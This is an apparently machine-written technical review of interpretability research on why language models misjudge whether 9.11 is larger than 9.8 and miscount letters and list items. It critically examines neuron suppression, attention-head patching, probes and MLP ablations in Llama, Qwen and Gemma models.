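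Interventions can address some of these criticisms, depending on what information they add. Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors by pushing internal vectors towards the code for the right answer. This shows that later layers can use that code, but because the researchers supplied the answer, it doesn't show that the model had already computed it.

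## Interventions on the 9.8 versus 9.11 error

If switching off part of a network improves its answers, that part may have been pushing it towards wrong ones. In October 2024, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported such an improvement on decimal comparisons. The study, *Monitor* by Meng, Huang and colleagues, offered the first concrete explanation of the 9.11 error in terms of competing circuits.

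### Bible verses and dates

Monitor is a tool that shows which neurons in a model's MLP blocks are active as the model processes a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 459,000 of these neurons, too many for people to examine one by one, so Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a language model to write a short description of each (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). Monitor groups active neurons with similar descriptions, and a user can strengthen or suppress a group by naming a concept.

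When Llama read the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the active groups included neurons described as concerning Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 9.11 comes after 9.8 when both are read as American dates. Both readings are common in training text, and a model that used either one might treat 9.11 as the larger number.

Transluce tested the idea on 1,280 comparisons. Llama got 55% of them right, only slightly better than guessing. With 500 of the Bible-verse neurons switched off, it got 76% right. Switching off random sets of neurons left accuracy between 54% and 57%. With this many questions, chance alone typically moves a percentage by about 1.4 points, so the random sets had no clear effect and the 21-point gain is not a fluke of sampling. (Sandoval describes the result as a 21% reduction in the error rate, but errors fell from 45% to 24%, which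 is almost half.)

In the toy example, the Bible-verse neurons would correspond to the component that adds 2.0 to the wrong answer. This reading is less certain given Transluce's caveats, including that suppressing any distraction might help, whatever its subject. Random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them will be almost inactive on a question about decimals, so switching them off will change little. A stricter comparison would use neurons that are just as active on the same numbers but have unrelated descriptions.

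A neuron's short description may also be incomplete, because a single neuron often serves several roles. A neuron that responds to Bible verses may also respond to section numbers or clock times, and the description may mention only one of these. Choi and colleagues report that their descriptions match the quality of a human expert's on automated measures, but even an expert's description can leave out some roles.

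Transluce also found the suspicious concepts on the same examples it used for testing. Among many groups of neurons, a few will help on a particular set of questions for reasons specific to that set. Choosing the neurons on one set of number pairs and testing them on another would remove this problem.

A higher average score does not necessarily mean the model is better at comparing decimals. If the neurons push it towards longer decimals, switching them off could simply make it prefer shorter ones. That would help with 9.8 and 9.11 but hurt with 9.8 and 9.93, so the two kinds of pair need separate scores.

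A user commenting on Transluce's launch announcement reported a similar fix for letter counting. Asked "How many rs are in berry?", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed them, Llama answered 2. This is an anecdote about one question, with no control. The question's wording also makes the confusion more likely, and asking about "the letter r" might have worked just as well.

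### The same question in different formats

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval found that the text around the decimal question can determine the answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always chose 9.11 when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it. It always chose 9.8 in what Sandoval calls the simple format, which has nothing before the question and "Answer:" after it. In Llama's official chat format, it was wrong 95% of the time.

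The paper is inconsistent about its results for the different prompt formats. Its introduction gives the chat format's error rate as 100%, and an appendix presents the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that reliably works. The appendix is probably mistaken, because the main text and the list of exact prompts both describe the "Q:" and "A:" format as failing, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to check.

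Both numbers appear in every version of the prompt, so the effect of format counts against a Bible-verse association as the whole explanation, just as it does against tokenization. Sandoval listed ten neurons that respond to "9.11", and none differed in activation by more than 0.12 between the simple and chat formats. The most active neuron had an activation of 1.68 in the simple format and 1.80 in the chat format. These may not be the neurons that Transluce switched off, but if the Bible-verse neurons are equally stable, something else must determine how much they affect the answer.

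The failing prompt has "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, while the working prompt has only "Answer:" after it. Llama processes text from left to right, so its vectors at "9.11" can reflect the "Q:" but not the ending. If "Q:" causes the error, the model may process the numbers differently from the start. If the ending causes it, the model processes the numbers in the same way but uses them differently when it begins its answer. Testing two more prompts, one with "Q:" and "Answer:" and one with only "A:", would separate these possibilities.

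Other comparison tasks are sensitive to wording too. Sasaki and colleagues found that models generally did better on "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" than on "Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, which is larger?" Writing "centimeter" instead of "cm" also made a small difference, but errors remained concentrated among nearly equal quantities in every version. That pattern is better evidence of how models compare quantities than the error rate on any single prompt.

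A prompt's wording can affect a model's answer regardless of the sizes of the numbers. In Yuchi and colleagues' test, Llama-2 copied the answer's position from the worked example. Asking about both "9.8 or 9.11" and "9.11 or 9.8" would check whether the decimal error also depends on order.

At least one model has made the error with the numbers in the opposite order. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned step by step and still chose 9.11, writing that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token, as Hindupur and colleagues note, so it never received "11" as a single token. The error can evidently occur without the token split on which the tokenization explanation relies. The model's written reasoning suggests that it compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers,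 rather than reading the figures as verses or dates, but that reasoning may not describe the calculation behind its answer.

Sandoval attributes the error to digit-by-digit storage, but stored digits alone would favour 9.8 unless the model misaligned or misread them.

### Replacing the attention output at layer 10

Sandoval first used the logit lens to look for the layer where the two formats diverge, and chose layer 25 of 32. In the simple format, the top prediction at that layer was "9", with a probability reported as 22.2% in the paper's text but 58.5% in a figure. In the failing format, the top prediction was "both", at 36.5%, and "9" had 0.3%.

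This measurement shows only that the model is more likely to begin its answer with a number in one format than in the other. It cannot show where the model makes the wrong comparison, because 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with the token "9". To see which number the model is more likely to give, one would have to compare the scores of "8" and "11" after it has written "9.".

Sandoval copied internal vectors between a working run, in which the model answered 9.8, and a failing run, in which it answered 9.11. Copying a whole layer's vectors from the working run into the failing one produced gibberish, but copying only the output of the attention heads at layer 10 made the model answer 9.8. Copying the attention output at layer 9 or 11, or the MLP output at layer 10, did not correct the answer. Copying the attention output from the failing run into the working one made the model answer 9.11.

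Together, the repair and its reverse are good evidence that information passing through layer 10 can decide the answer to this question.

Patching the heads at layer 10 mainly transfers the effects of the format, because both prompts contain the same two numbers. The patch may work simply because the later layers then process the failing prompt as if it were in the simple format, so it does not show that these heads compare numbers. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) reviews methodological work on patching that recommends this kind of caution. A successful patch shows that a component contributes under particular conditions, and the result can change with the choice of prompts and the measure of success.

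The details of the replacement make it even harder to tell what information moved. Sandoval matched the two prompts by token position, counting from the beginning, but the extra "Q:" in the failing prompt shifts every token after it. If "Q:" takes up two tokens, the output computed at "bigger" in the working prompt replaces the output at "Which" in the failing one. The paper also describes the procedure in two ways, sometimes as replacing the heads' outputs and sometimes as replacing the attention weights, which determine how much each head takes from each token.

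Sandoval tested and rejected the explanation that tokens belonging to the format crowd out the numbers. These tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in failing prompts and 59.4% in working ones, but adjusting their share to between 40% and 60% did not affect the error.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

The paper reports that the repair succeeded in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. All the trials used the same question at temperature zero, where the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. Sandoval also ran the prompts one at a time to keep the results deterministic. Apart from tiny numerical differences, every run should therefore give the same answer as the first.

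The confidence interval treats the runs as independent. If a repair succeeds with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is

pⁿ

If the repair works with probability p, the chance of getting 1,000 successes in 1,000 independent trials drops below 5% once p is below 99.7%, which matches the lower end of the reported interval. The chance of getting a single success in one trial drops below 5% only when p is below 5%. Repeating one prompt a thousand times shows that the computer is consistent, but gives almost no evidence of how often the repair would work on other questions.

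The test on other numbers is therefore more important, and it covers only five pairs.

| Numbers | Simple format | "Q:" and "A:" format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Failed |

Sandoval writes that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears, and puts this at 80% of the pairs. According to the table, the error appeared in two pairs and the repair worked on one.

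The pairs also cast doubt on the simpler explanations of the error. Treating the digits after the point as whole numbers gives the wrong answer for all five pairs, yet Llama got only two wrong. Reading the numbers as verses or dates would also put 8.12 after 8.7, but Llama got that pair right. Both errors involve a number ending in .11, which might matter or might be a coincidence in such a small sample.

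Sandoval suggests that the repair failed because 10.9 and 10.11 split into tokens differently from 9.8 and 9.11. But "10" is a single token in Llama 3, just as "9" is.

An appendix reports error rates for several other models, from 5% for an instruction-tuned Gemma model to 95% for Pythia-160M. Sandoval says each model ran ten times on the same prompt, but ten runs can produce only multiples of 10%, so the 5% and 95% rates are unexplained. The reported rates are too uncertain to show which models share the error or whether instruction tuning affects it.

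### Why even and odd head numbers should not matter

Layer 10 of Llama has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval claims that replacing the outputs of any eight even-numbered heads repairs the error, while replacing seven or fewer never does. No combination of odd-numbered heads repairs it, even all sixteen together. Sandoval concludes that even heads handle numerical comparison and odd heads do something else.

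Other parts of the paper contradict this. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads, and no subset achieves even partial success. In one figure, each even head succeeds when used alone, but in the next panel, fewer than eight always fail.

The number of experiments is also hard to reconcile with the reported computing time. Sandoval reports testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. Sixteen heads have 65,535 possible combinations, so testing both groups would take about 6.6 million runs. The paper gives a total computing time of four to five hours, and finishing in five would require more than 360 runs per second, with the prompts going through the model one at a time.

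A more basic objection is that head numbers are largely arbitrary. The output of an attention layer is a sum over its heads:

output = head₀ + head₁ + … + head₃₁

An attention layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads does not affect the sum. Li and Shen (2026) explain in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that if all of a head's weights move together, the layer computes exactly the same function. Swapping heads 0 and 1 in Llama would therefore leave the model's answers unchanged, even though the head that was even-numbered would now be odd-numbered.

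Llama 3's architecture slightly restricts how its attention heads can be reordered. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 attention heads but only 8 key-value heads. Each group of four neighbouring heads shares one set of keys and values, the vectors used to determine where a head attends and what it copies. A reordering has to keep these groups together, which still allows more than four quadrillion orders. Each group contains two even and two odd heads, so the restriction provides no reason for even heads to differ from odd ones.

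An error in the code or the analysis is a much more likely explanation than chance for why the sixteen useful heads are all in even positions. If training were equally likely to put them in any sixteen of the 32 positions, the probability of this arrangement would be about 1 in 600 million.

Sandoval explains the threshold of eight using features from a sparse autoencoder. On this account, a correct comparison requires five particular features to be active, and each even head contributes to two or three of them. Any eight heads cover all five features, but seven are only guaranteed to cover four. This does not explain why seven heads always fail. Choosing one head for each feature would cover all five, so some sets of five heads should work.

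The features' roles are unclear. The main text describes features 25523 and 22441 as detectors of the prompt's format and reports that, at layer 10, they are about 1.5 and 1.6 times as active in the failing format. An appendix gives the same ratios for layer 13 but describes the two features as processing numbers. Sandoval acknowledges that the descriptions are based on when the features are active, not on tests of what they do.

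Sandoval also reports that the repair works only when at least 60% of the attention pattern comes from the working run, and interprets the sudden change as a sign of separate "computational modes". But a gradual change in the answers' scores can look sudden at temperature zero, because the model always gives the answer with the higher score. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 0.6 with no replacement, and the lead shrinks by 0.1 for every 10% of the pattern replaced. The model would then switch from always giving the wrong answer to always giving the right one at 60%. Reporting the scores as well as the success rates would show whether the change is gradual.

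The even-heads claim has nevertheless spread. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* repeats it and adds that the repair improved accuracy by 60%, apparently confusing accuracy with the replacement threshold. No published replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by December 2026. Replication is possible in this field, since *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* reproduced the main findings of an earlier study of competing mechanisms in two models and extended the experiments to Llama 3.1 8B.

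### No agreed circuit

Transluce changed Llama's answers to decimal questions by switching off neurons in MLP blocks, while Sandoval did so by replacing the output of attention heads at layer 10. These interventions act on different components but could affect parts of the same process. Attention at layer 10 might carry information about the format, which then affects how strongly later neurons respond to 9.11 as a verse or a date.

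One could test this by repeating the layer-10 replacement while holding the Bible-verse neurons in later layers at their original values. The repair should then fail if it works through those neurons. Hindupur and colleagues used this method on comparisons of two-digit whole numbers in Qwen2.5-7B. Freezing 12 neurons, six in each of two neighbouring layers, greatly weakened the effect of patching the numbers. Their experiments used 1,000 random pairs of numbers, each in both orders.

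Even that circuit may not be the only one. Hindupur and colleagues say their patches show which components are sufficient to change the answer, and that the model might not need them. They also did not test decimals, so a circuit for choosing between 60 and 10 does not explain why a model would choose 9.11 over 9.8.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) shows how a repair could be tested more strictly. It examines another small but consequential mistake, in which a model gets a plus or minus sign wrong but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. Agarwal et al. used one set of cases to choose the layers and a direction in the residual stream, fixed their criteria for success, and only then tested the intervention on new cases. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 new errors in which the model had written a minus in an integration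 problem. Random directions had no such effect.

The same intervention also introduced errors where the minus sign was correct, so it made the model less likely to write a minus but no better at choosing signs. The equivalent check for decimals would be to switch off the Bible-verse neurons and ask the model which of two verses, or two software versions, comes later. If the neurons support reading numbers as verse or version numbers, the model should get worse at these questions as it gets better at comparing decimals.

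A failed repair can also mislead. In Phi-4, Agarwal and colleagues located the layers that wrote the sign as clearly as in the other models, but subtracting the direction corrected almost none of the errors. About 15 layers wrote the same sign, and its lead over the alternative was several times larger than in the other models. Similarly, Sandoval's failed replacements at layers 9 and 11 do not show that those layers play no part in the decimal error. They may contribute too little on their own to change the answer.

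## Interventions on counting errors

Sandoval tested the decimal repair on only five pairs of numbers. Counting errors are easier to study at scale, because researchers can generate thousands of questions with known answers. Three studies from 2026 conclude that open models represent the right count internally, but that components in the late layers push the answer towards a wrong number. If so, a probe should recover the right count even when the model answers wrongly, and removing those components should restore the right answer.

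### Letters in words

Datta and colleagues tested twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33%. The base models scored about 33%, and larger models did no better. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between 1 and 2 and scored around 40%.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe trained on a single token in the early layers predicted a letter's count within that token with over 90% accuracy. At the end of the word, probes predicted the total with over 80% accuracy. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy stayed below 80% in every layer. Some of the information therefore never reaches the answer position, and the late layers cannot explain this loss.

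None of the test words appeared in the probes' training data, so the probes could not have memorised the answers. But their task was easier than the model's, because each letter had its own probe, which only had to find where the vector records that letter. The model has to use the letter in the question to select the right count, then express it as a number. The probes might pass the test even if the vector recorded the spelling of "distribution" without any counting. For a rare letter such as q, the probe probably only had to distinguish zero from one, because few words contain two. Success with a single probe trained on some letters and tested on others would be better evidence that the model has counted.

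Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one through the late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP block in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the widening came from the last MLP block, which added about 7.5 points. They call such components a "negative circuit" that suppresses the right answer.

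The gap can widen without any suppression of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 3, and in a middle layer "1" and "3" both have a probability near zero because the leading candidates are not numbers. If the model ends up giving 60% to "1" and 20% to "3", the gap has widened by 40 points, although "3" has also become more probable. The averages include only questions the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end. The late blocks may simply make "1" more probable whatever the word, which would help on words where 1 is the right answer.

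A fixed answer could also explain other patterns in the data. If a model always answers 1, its accuracy on any group of words is the share of those words that contain the letter once. The drop in accuracy as words split into more tokens may therefore reflect letter counts rather than tokenization. A model that always answers 1 would also fail on every word that begins and ends with the letter, and Datta and colleagues did find low accuracy on those words.

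Activation patching did not identify any attention head that clearly carries the count to the answer. The study swapped "apple" for "ada", or the letter a for p, then restored some activations from the original run. Restoring one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the right answer less likely, which is consistent with the idea that some components suppress it. The study did not test any repairs, such as switching off the late blocks.

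### Ten apples

Venkatesh, in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, switched off such a block. The task was to count the word "apple" in a list of ten apples. Every word was a single token, so the task required no knowledge of spelling. The table gives the answers of five instruction-tuned models. The right answer is 9 for the list with a banana and 10 for the others.

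| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Nine apples and a banana, spaces | Ten different words, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Venkatesh ran each prompt ten times, but like Sandoval's thousand runs, the repeats add almost nothing, so each entry is effectively a single observation.

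Putting commas between the apples corrected the count in two of the three models that had failed. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is well supported, because line breaks or vertical bars between the words also worked, even when the instruction stayed the same. The paper contradicts itself about Qwen2.5-1.5B, reporting in its main results that commas fixed the error but later stating that no separator did.

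### From 12 to 8 in layer 14

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers. Venkatesh used the logit lens to find which number from 1 to 19 scored highest at each stage of the model's last few layers. For ten apples separated by spaces, the highest-scoring number changed as follows.

| Layer | On entering | After attention | After the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
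| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first two rows mean little because the top token overall was not a number until layer 13. By then, it was 12. Attention in layer 14 did not change this, but the MLP block in the same layer made 8 the top token. The right answer, 10, was among the top five tokens from layer 14 to the end but never ranked first.

In this readout, the block replaced one wrong answer with another, although Venkatesh describes it as overwriting a correctly encoded count. The 12 also ranked first on entering layer 14 for lists of 7, 8, 9, 12 and 15 apples, so it was not an estimate of this particular list. A probe could tell the lists apart from the vectors at that layer, so the block's input must differ between lists, contrary to Venkatesh's inference that it is the same whatever the count. The logit lens does not reveal these differences because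 it shows only which number ranks first.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the readout looks more like a right answer being overwritten. For a list of ten apples, 14 became the top answer in layer 22, 10 replaced it in layer 24, and the MLP block in layer 26 restored 14. But 10 was also the top answer at the input to layer 26 when the list had 11 or 12 apples, so the model may have had the right answer for ten apples partly by luck.

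### Removing the block

The stronger test is to remove the block and check the model's answer. Venkatesh set the output of the layer-14 block in Llama-3.2-1B to zero. For the layer-26 block in Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh either set its output to zero or replaced it with the block's average output on lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 averaged |
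|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the smaller model, removing the block corrected no errors and made the only right answer wrong. For ten apples, the example traced above, the answer stayed at 8. The block writes an 8, but the rest of the network produces 8 without it. For the longest lists, the answer changed from 8 to 16. These results show that the block can influence the answer, but they do not show that it prevents the model from answering correctly.

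The results for the larger model support Venkatesh's account more. With the averaged output, three of the six answers were right and the other three were off by one. The answers also rose with the length of the list. If Venkatesh used the same average for every list, the information about length must have come from the rest of the network, and the block had been overriding it. Setting the output to zero worked less well, perhaps because it disrupts the later layers more.

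The model does not always answer 14 when the block pushes it towards 14. With the original wording, the block added 1.75 to the lead of 14 over 10. When Venkatesh began the question with "How many times", the block still added 1.06, but the model answered 10. This fits the competing-circuit account, but it means that such a push is not enough to predict an error.

Venkatesh argues that the default applies only to lists of words. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten copies of "cat", "the" or "X". For digits, it answered 10 for ten copies of 1 or 0, and 9 for ten 7s. Correct counting and a different default close to 10 would explain the digit answers equally well, because every list had ten items. Testing digit lists of several lengths would distinguish between these explanations.

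### A count or a length

Venkatesh's probes on Llama-3.2-1B explained more than 99% of the variation in the number of apples in a list, from the first layer onwards. The probes used 13 lists, containing 3 to 15 apples. Each extra apple also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have detected the position of the last token rather than the count. A network can compute position from attention weights, much as it can compute a count.

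A model can count a list of only apples correctly from the list's length alone, so finding the length in its vectors does not show that it has matched each word to the one in the question. When the list included a banana, Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the number of words in the list rather than the number of apples. It did not always report the length, since it answered 1 when a single apple appeared among bananas. Training a probe on lists of the same length but with different numbers of apples would show whether the vectors contain the length or the number of apples.

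The banana also weakens Venkatesh's evidence that a loss of focus does not cause the errors. Attention was spread similarly for ten apples and for nine apples with a banana, but Llama-3.2-1B got both wrong. For that model, the comparison therefore cannot show whether attention is spread differently when the count is correct.

### The same lists, different errors

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues used far more prompts in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave seven instruction-tuned models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items were inside the brackets. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, or random strings such as "7nyh5".

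The table shows each model's accuracy on common words and random strings, how much better it did on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15, and how many of its wrong answers were too low. The even–odd difference covers all five kinds of list, but the last column covers only common words.

| Model | Common words → random strings | Even minus odd, in points | Wrong answers that were too low |
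|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% → 92% | +40 | 46% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% → 70% | +39 | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% → 77% | +36 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% → 46% | +24 | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% → 93% | +10 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% → 45% | +5 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% → 54% | −24 | 99% |

Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of ten common words correctly every time but lists of eleven only 5% of the time, usually answering 12. Its accuracy rose again to 75% on lists of twelve, so it was not gradually losing track as lists got longer. OLMo's wrong answers clustered around a few mid-range numbers, and Llama's were nearly always too low. Models from the same family did not always make the same errors. Gemma 2 9B tended to give one fixed number for long lists, so it happened to do better on odd lengths than on even ones.

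The random strings test the tokenization explanation, which predicts that items split into more tokens are harder to count. Eleven random strings took up 49 tokens in Qwen, compared with 11 for eleven common words, yet all seven models counted the strings more accurately. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may outweigh any harm from the extra tokens. The result rules out a simple link between the number of tokens and errors in list counting, but it is less informative about letter counting, where the tokens hide the letters.

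Ait Hou and colleagues also included a two-word item such as "new york" in lists to test whether Qwen 2.5 32B was counting items or chunks of text between spaces. For lists with an even number of items, the model gave the number of items 65% to 78% of the time and the number of chunks at most 12.5% of the time. The test cannot distinguish the two explanations for lists with an odd number of items. For example, a list of 11 items has 12 chunks, and 12 is also the model's usual wrong answer for 11 items.

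Part of the even–odd pattern existed before instruction tuning. On common words, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B did 47 points better at even lengths than at odd ones, and the instruction-tuned version did 77 points better. The researchers could not find the source of the pattern in training text. The frequency of a number in 50,000 documents from OLMo's training mix correlated with OLMo's accuracy at counting to it (0.66), but the correlation was −0.12 for counts of eight or more. The overall correlation may mostly reflect that small numbers are both common and easy to count to.

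### What the probes found behind wrong answers

Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on 520 lists of common words. When a model answered wrongly, the probe for its last layer still identified the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a result from 13 prompts, but most of these words are probably single tokens too, so the count again rises with the length of the prompt. Testing the same probes on random strings would help separate count from length, because the number of tokens in a random string is a poor guide to the number of items.

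The probes did not extrapolate to numbers above their training range. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it predicted about 10 for all of them and was never right. A probe trained on every length except the one tested was more than 70% accurate at lengths 11 to 14.

The number the model gave was harder to read. On the same wrong answers, probes trained to predict the model's own answer were right only 40% to 76% of the time, even though the model computes its next token from the vector these probes read. One likely reason is that Qwen and Gemma write 11 and 12 as two tokens each. At the position the probe reads, the model only has to choose the leading 1, and it determines the second digit one token later.

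The researchers therefore also examined the second digit, by supplying the leading 1 and applying the logit lens to a sample of wrong answers from Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B. In all three models, the right digit led in the middle layers and the wrong one overtook it in the late layers. For one list of eleven items, Qwen 32B ended with a probability of 88.5% for the wrong digit, "2", and 11.1% for the right one, "1". These results fit the overwriting account better than the trace of Llama-3.2-1B does, because the right number never led in that trace.

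### A repair that breaks more answers than it fixes

Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B tend to turn odd counts into even ones, so Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether the same repair works in each. They multiplied the output of a late MLP block by −0.5, reversing the output's direction and halving its size. They tested each model on lists of 11, 13 or 15 common words that it had miscounted, just over 100 per model. The researchers chose the best layer using half of these errors and measured success on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits.

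The repair fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen 32B, 25% in Qwen 14B and 5.5% in Gemma 27B. Earlier trials on eight errors per family had suggested rates of 75% for Qwen and about 69% for Gemma. With so few errors and many layers to choose from, some layer was likely to look good by chance. Transluce's choice of neurons has the same problem.

In Qwen 32B, the intervention corrected 84 wrong answers, about a fifth of the errors, but made 182 right answers wrong. If these figures cover all 1,300 lists, it lowered the model's accuracy from about 70% to 63%.

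Turning the block's output up or down involved a similar trade-off. Across the strengths Ait Hou and colleagues tested in Qwen 32B, accuracy on even lengths rose from 75.5% to 86.5% as accuracy on odd lengths fell from 65.3% to 58.1%. The block seems to favour even numbers, which helps when the count is even and hurts when it is odd. This is still a competing influence, but it differs from detecting the right answer and suppressing it.

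Another intervention added a vector meant to shift the model from its wrong answer towards the right one. Building this vector required knowing the right answer in advance, because it was made from the average vectors for the two counts. Even with this help, the best version fixed only 33% of the errors in Qwen 32B, 43% in Qwen 14B and 28% in Gemma. In Gemma, it also cut accuracy from 100% to 35% on a set of questions the model had previously got right.

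The researchers also could not predict which models the MLP repair would help. Based on how widely the wrong answers were spread, they expected it to do almost nothing for Mistral-Small-24B, but it fixed 28% of the errors.

### Counts that do not line up with the digits

Another account puts the fault in the last step, where the model turns its vector into scores for tokens. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes that models store the count in a direction that the digits' output vectors do not pick up. Suppose the final vector is

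h = h₀ + n·c

where n is the count and c is the direction that records it. The logit of digit k, whose output vector is u_k, is then

h·u_k = h₀·u_k + n(c·u_k)

If c is at right angles to every digit's vector u_k, then every c·u_k is zero and the count n drops out of the formula. The model gives the same answer whatever n is, although a probe can still read n from the component along c.

Garcia tested Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models with passages that mention cats and other animals, followed by a question about the number of cats. The passages varied in length, spacing and the numbers of cats and other animals, which makes it harder for a probe to predict the count from passage length alone. Probes explained more than 99% of the variation in the count.

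In Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity between the probes' directions and the number tokens' output vectors averaged 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. Garcia suggests that training never aligned the probes' directions with the output vectors because digits in text are mostly dates, list numbers and the like, and seldom answers to counting questions. Further training on counting increased the similarity, but training on sums did not.

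To test whether poor alignment caused the errors, Garcia retrained only Qwen3-8B's output vectors for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model was limited to those nine tokens. When it could write freely, accuracy was zero, because it never produced a digit in the few tokens allowed. The retrained vectors are in effect a new probe replacing the old output layer, so their success shows that the final vector contains the count, but not that poor alignment caused the original errors. The new vectors also cut accuracy in chat format from 91% to 45.6%.

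Garcia's own results include strong evidence against alignment as the main cause of the counting errors. On more natural prompts, such as a description of a park with several dogs, Qwen3-8B gave the right count 88.7% of the time. The overlap on these prompts was 0.015, no higher than when the model failed, so overlap cannot explain why it succeeded. The model may use other directions, or a combination of several, to choose the digit.

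Some of the failure also comes from Garcia's method, which compares only the digit scores at the first token and so takes a digit as the answer even when the model would have written something else. In the main test, the most likely next token was not a digit for any of 600 prompts. In chat format, Qwen3-8B usually began with the marker that opens its written reasoning, and it reached the 91% by writing more before it answered.

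Garcia got better results by training small additions to the attention weights (LoRA), which raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1% on a mixture of counting and addition. Adding the same kind of weights to the MLP blocks gave 96% on the animal passages, yet the right digit still ranked 3,384th in the logit lens. The model can evidently answer correctly without the alignment Garcia measured. As with Yuchi and colleagues' fine-tuning on number comparison, the extra training may also have taught the model a new way to do the task.

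### Is the right count there but unused?

The studies by Datta, Venkatesh, Ait Hou and Garcia all find that a probe can do better than the model's own answer. *RepProbe* (2026) found the same in a video model that counts repeated actions. The researchers trained probes on the vector from which the model produces its first answer token, so information about the count had reached the last step. Here too, a probe might read something correlated with the count, such as clip length, and the researchers tested for this separately.

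Editing the readable count is a direct way to test whether a model uses it. Ait Hou and colleagues changed the value that their probe reads to the correct count, but this did not fix the errors. Dai and Fan ran a larger set of these tests for *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, using long rows of identical items and six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

Dai and Fan set the vector's value along the count direction to a different number at the last token of the prompt. This hardly ever changed the answer in any model or layer they tested. When they instead copied the whole final-layer vector from another prompt, the model began its answer as it would have for that prompt, even after they restored the original value along the count direction. Whatever determines the answer at that point therefore lies mostly outside the direction the probe uses.

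The count that a probe can read seems to matter more at an earlier stage. Shifting it at the positions of the items, about halfway through the network, changed the answer in three of the six models. Replacing the internal vectors of the last few items with vectors from a different row carried over that row's count. So models build up something like a running count across the list. The number a probe reads at the end may be left over from that process and no longer used by the final layers.

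Dai and Fan also found that the count becomes less exact when the models fail. They fitted their readout on rows short enough for the model to count reliably, then applied it to longer ones. In the earliest layer tested, the readout still rose with the true count in all six models, but more slowly than on the short rows. In the last layer, it fell as the count rose. No layer gave the exact count. Ait Hou and colleagues saw a similar failure when they tested a probe on lists longer than those it was trained on. Part of this failure may come from the readout rather than the model, because their probes did recover the higher counts when trained on longer lists.

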